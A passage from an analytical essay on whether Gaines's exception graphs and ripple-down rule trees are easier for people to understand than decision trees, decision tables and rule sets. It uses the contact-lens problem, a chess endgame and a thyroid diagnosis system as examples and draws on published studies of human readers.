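- She can work out the answer for a case. With the graph in front of her, she finds the right lenses for a given patient.
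- She learns something she can use without it. A week later, with no graph, she still chooses correctly, even for kinds of patient she never practised on.

A structure can have one of these merits and lack another. The chess master who saw Quinlan's 177-node tree could presumably have followed it to the right answer for any position by checking attributes in turn, but he learned nothing about chess from it.

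Gaines argued for all four. On size and familiarity, he ranked several kinds of structure by how easily people absorb them, with neural networks at the bottom. He considered compact production rules not much better if their premises had no clear relation to one another. He thought taxonomies, in which concepts inherit properties from those above them, were probably the easiest, and noted that much of the scientific literature uses them to organise knowledge. An exception graph has a similar form, so it would also rank well, but he cites no experiment in support. He also expected people to understand the graphs easily because the inference procedure was simple, which is a claim about working out answers. He made his strongest claim in his study of the pawn endgame, where he concluded that Induct had produced a description that a person could absorb and use.

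He measured only one of the four, size. He used a program, not people, to check that his graphs gave the right answers. He also found that Induct's pawn graph resembled the one built from the chess experts' plan, which is indirect evidence that Induct's graph used the experts' concepts in a familiar way. No player tried to learn the endgame from either graph.

He acknowledged that psychological studies were needed "to give substance to the intuitions" behind his work. He cited as an example Nosek and Roth's 1990 study, which compared predicate logic, a symbolic language for exact statements, with semantic networks as ways of communicating knowledge. A semantic network looks much like an exception graph, so a similar comparison could show whether a diagram helps, but whether exceptions help is a separate question.

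### What a smaller graph saves the reader

In the rook-against-knight endgame, the ID3 tree has 30 nodes and the factored exception graph has 7. A reader who wants the answer for one position follows only one path through the tree, so for them the difference in size matters less than it seems.

Most positions need only a few tests in the tree, according to the case counts Gaines prints with it. The first test, whether the three pieces are in line, settles 324 of the 647 positions. The second settles another 162 and the third another 81. No position needs more than seven tests, and the average is about two. The exception graph has the same three tests in a single node, and a reader can stop as soon as one of them fails. The reader therefore does the same work with either structure for 567 of the 647 positions.

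The graph helps much more with a different question, such as when the game is lost. The tree has eight leaves for "lost" where the graph has one, so a reader of the tree has to combine eight paths to see what they have in common.

In *Designing Visual Languages for Description Logics*, Gaines used the lens problem, telling a later program only that a patient had been prescribed contact lenses and asking what followed. The program worked through four possible situations before concluding that her tear production must be normal. A person can see this at a glance in the eight-node graph, because "tear production normal" is above both kinds of lens.

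So the best structure depends on what the reader is doing. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) lists several uses experts have for a readable classifier, a structure that sorts cases into classes. They can use it to classify cases without a computer, explain individual results, validate and improve the classifier, confirm hypotheses and discover new knowledge. Looking up one patient is an example of the first use. Gaines cared most about discovery, for which his graphs are more useful.

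### Experiments with readers

There may be a published test of exception graphs or ripple-down trees on human readers, but none of the experiments below is one.

*An experimental evaluation of comprehensibility aspects of knowledge structures derived through induction* (Kontogiannis and Moustakis, 2002) cites Gaines's paper and reports an experiment with similar aims, on industrial fault diagnosis. Kontogiannis and Moustakis used a model of human learning to reorganise structures learned by C4.5 into hierarchies, varying how abstract the descriptions were and whether the goal structure was "shallow" or "deep". Participants had to learn the structures and then apply what they had learned to new tasks.

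This test is demanding because a person can trace a path correctly and remember nothing afterwards. Kontogiannis and Moustakis considered their approach promising, but their hierarchies organised goals and levels of abstraction rather than defaults and exceptions. A good result for those hierarchies would therefore not apply to Gaines's graphs.

The most relevant comparison of notations is *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans et al., 2011). Participants solved problems using four formats: decision tables, binary decision trees, ordinary if-then rules, and "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several attributes in one formula. They answered significantly more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables, and in a vote after the test they clearly preferred them for ease of use.

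A decision table gives each attribute a column and each combination of values a row. The lens problem fits into seven rows (a dash means that the attribute makes no difference):

| Tear production | Astigmatic | Prescription | Age | Lenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reduced | – | – | – | none |
| normal | no | short-sighted | young or pre-presbyopic | soft |
| normal | no | short-sighted | presbyopic | none |
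| normal | no | long-sighted | – | soft |
| normal | yes | short-sighted | – | hard |
| normal | yes | long-sighted | young | hard |
| normal | yes | long-sighted | pre-presbyopic or presbyopic | none |

This table contains "normal" six times, a kind of repetition that factoring removes. If each row counts as a rule, Gaines's formula gives the table a complexity of 14.2, close to the ID3 tree's 14.8 and about twice the eight-node graph's 6.8. Huysmans and colleagues did not use the lens problem or test exception graphs, so their result does not show that this table is easier to use than the graph. It does suggest that a format can contain a lot of repetition and still be the easiest to use.

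*Re-interpreting rules interpretability* (Adilova, Kamp and colleagues, 2023) cites a comparison of four ways to display rules, using text or graphics, with or without aligning the conditions on the same attribute. People did better when the conditions were aligned. One likely reason is that a reader can scan down a column. Graphics had a smaller advantage over text. The experiments used small sets of rules, so they provide little evidence about a laboratory's knowledge base.

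These findings suggest that exception graphs should help readers a little by being visual, but make understanding harder by scattering the conditions on an attribute. In the lens graph, "young" is in one branch and "presbyopic" in another, so a reader who wants to know how age affects the decision has to find both.

### Whether smaller means clearer

Gaines never claimed that the smallest graph was always the clearest. Several surveys of people reading decision trees have since found that simple measures of size correspond poorly to how easy the trees are to understand.

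Part of the problem is that a structure can become smaller by requiring the reader to infer more. The last row of the decision table shows that older, long-sighted patients with astigmatism get no lenses, while a trainee using the exception graph has to infer this from the default.

Extra words can also make a rule easier to understand. Mentioning stained teeth would have made MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children longer, but a student could then have seen the reason for it. However, justifications were more persuasive to the auditors in Ye and Johnson's experiment, and a longer rule may likewise be more persuasive without being easier to understand.

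Adilova and colleagues observe that trees with hundreds of nodes and collections of hundreds of rules are too large for people to take in, even though each rule is readable. Michie's story about the chess tree fits this. I think reducing 177 nodes to a dozen probably helps almost anyone, but the difference between Gaines's scores of 6.2 and 6.6 for two chess graphs doesn't show which is clearer.

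### The case for a general rule first

Apart from any effect on size, exceptions could help readers by letting them start with a rule that is usually right. Gaines writes that people often express knowledge this way and that the experts he worked with found rules with exceptions natural.

Gaines also used the lens problem in teaching. Students readily found that patients with normal tear production get hard lenses if they are astigmatic and soft lenses if they are not. If everyone else gets no lenses, these two general rules are right for 21 of the 24 patients. The students tested the rules on the table, then added two exceptions that corrected the other three cases. Gaines reports this from experience, with no comparison group that learned from a tree or a table.

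Adilova and colleagues apply a similar idea to rule sets that are too large to read. Their program combines similar rules into broader ones that can have some exceptions. In one example, the broad rule is that a walk lasts 30 to 40 minutes in winds of up to 10 km/h. It covers two narrower rules that agree with it and one exception, which gives a walk of 25 to 30 minutes in winds of 8 to 10 km/h. Three of the four rules agree, including the broad rule itself, so its "coherence coefficient" is 3/4. The user sets the minimum coefficient. A lower minimum allows more exceptions and makes the description simpler.

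The original rules still make the predictions, and a user can trace each broad rule in the description back to the narrower ones behind it. This seems a good compromise for a reader who wants an overview first. But the coefficient measures agreement between rules, so it can't show whether the overview gives a person an accurate understanding.

### Three reversals in one sentence

The strongest case against exceptions is the sentence Gaines wrote to explain Induct's chess graph. With his slip of "won" for "safe" corrected, it has this form: the game is safe unless A, when it is lost, unless B, when it is safe, unless C, when it is lost. The letters stand for these conditions:

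- A: the black king, rook and knight are in line, the rook bears on both of the others, and the knight is either 3 from the black king or 1 from the white king.
- B: the black king is 1 from the rook.
- C: the rook is 1 from the white king.

Suppose a reader remembers only the beginning of the sentence. Gaines's case counts show how she would do:

| What she remembers | Positions judged correctly (of 647) | Lost positions recognised (of 34) |
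|---|---|---|
| safe | 613 | 0 |
| safe unless A | 637 | 34 |
| safe unless A, unless B | 643 | 30 |
| the whole sentence | 647 | 34 |

The first exception corrects most of the default's errors, which supports putting the general rule first. But the default alone, though right for almost 95 per cent of positions, is useless to a player because it misses every lost one. The third row is more troubling, because a reader who remembers the second "unless" and forgets the third gets more positions right overall than one who stopped at A, but now thinks that four lost positions are safe.

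The same knowledge can be stated without nesting. The game is lost if A is true and either B is false or C is true. This is the logic of the larger factored graph, which uses one "and" and one "or" instead of three reversals. Gaines's slip came at the second reversal, and Wielinga and Heyninck's explanation of the heart-disease rule, which also involved nested exceptions, was also inconsistent.

Research on negation gives some support to the worry. In a dissertation on syllogisms (arguments that draw a conclusion from premises), Carroll found that people took longer to store complex negative sentences than affirmative ones. The delays were not additive, and premises with two negatives were slightly easier than those with one. Complex wording did not affect how long people then took to verify a conclusion. By analogy, nested exceptions might slow people most on first reading. But readers of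 the chess sentence also have to keep track of which conclusion currently stands.

Drawing the exceptions may be better than writing them out. Gaines thought that both of his chess graphs were clearer than the sentences describing them, and a reader can at least point to the latest conclusion on a graph. But an arrow in an exception graph can lead either to a further condition, as from the lens default to "tear production normal", or to an exception, as from "soft lenses" to "presbyopic and short-sighted". The reader can tell which it is only by checking whether the lower node has a conclusion. Gaines's rule for reading a node failed when the node's children had no conclusions.

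In his later work on visual languages, he asked that each graphical construction have one meaning that is simple to explain and applies everywhere. His later lens diagram comes closer to this standard. Its exceptions have their own names, "exception soft" and "exception hard", and the rule for each kind of lens explicitly requires its exception to be false. The diagram also defines every attribute and is much busier than the eight-node graph.

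### Reading a large ripple-down tree

A ripple-down tree makes it easy to see why one case received a conclusion, but hard to find all the cases that would receive it. When a pathologist asks why a patient received a comment, the program can show her the rules on a single path. If she asks which patients receive that comment, she has to search the whole tree.

Compton's rebuilt thyroid system had about 550 rules for 61 conclusions, or roughly nine for each. To learn when the program gives a particular diagnosis, a reader would have to collect all the rules for it, add the conditions above each one, and allow for the exceptions below. For a rule near the end of a long chain, the reader would also have to remember all the earlier rules that had failed.

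Multiple-classification rules avoid this last difficulty, but the rules for one conclusion can still be far apart. An exception graph can bring them together at a shared node, though this may require a tangle of arrows.

In the commercial logs, the experts who maintain these systems add rules to large knowledge bases as quickly as to small ones, so they evidently manage without an overview. That is an advantage for a laboratory, but a safety inspector who had to judge the program as a whole, or a student who hoped to learn about thyroid disease from it, would still need one.

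Gaines acknowledged that his first graphs left open whether the method would work on larger problems, and offered the pawn endgame as evidence that it did. But that problem has a fixed set of cases and is small compared with a commercial system with thousands of rules. He had already run hundreds of the thyroid rules in KRS, but running them did not require anyone to read them.
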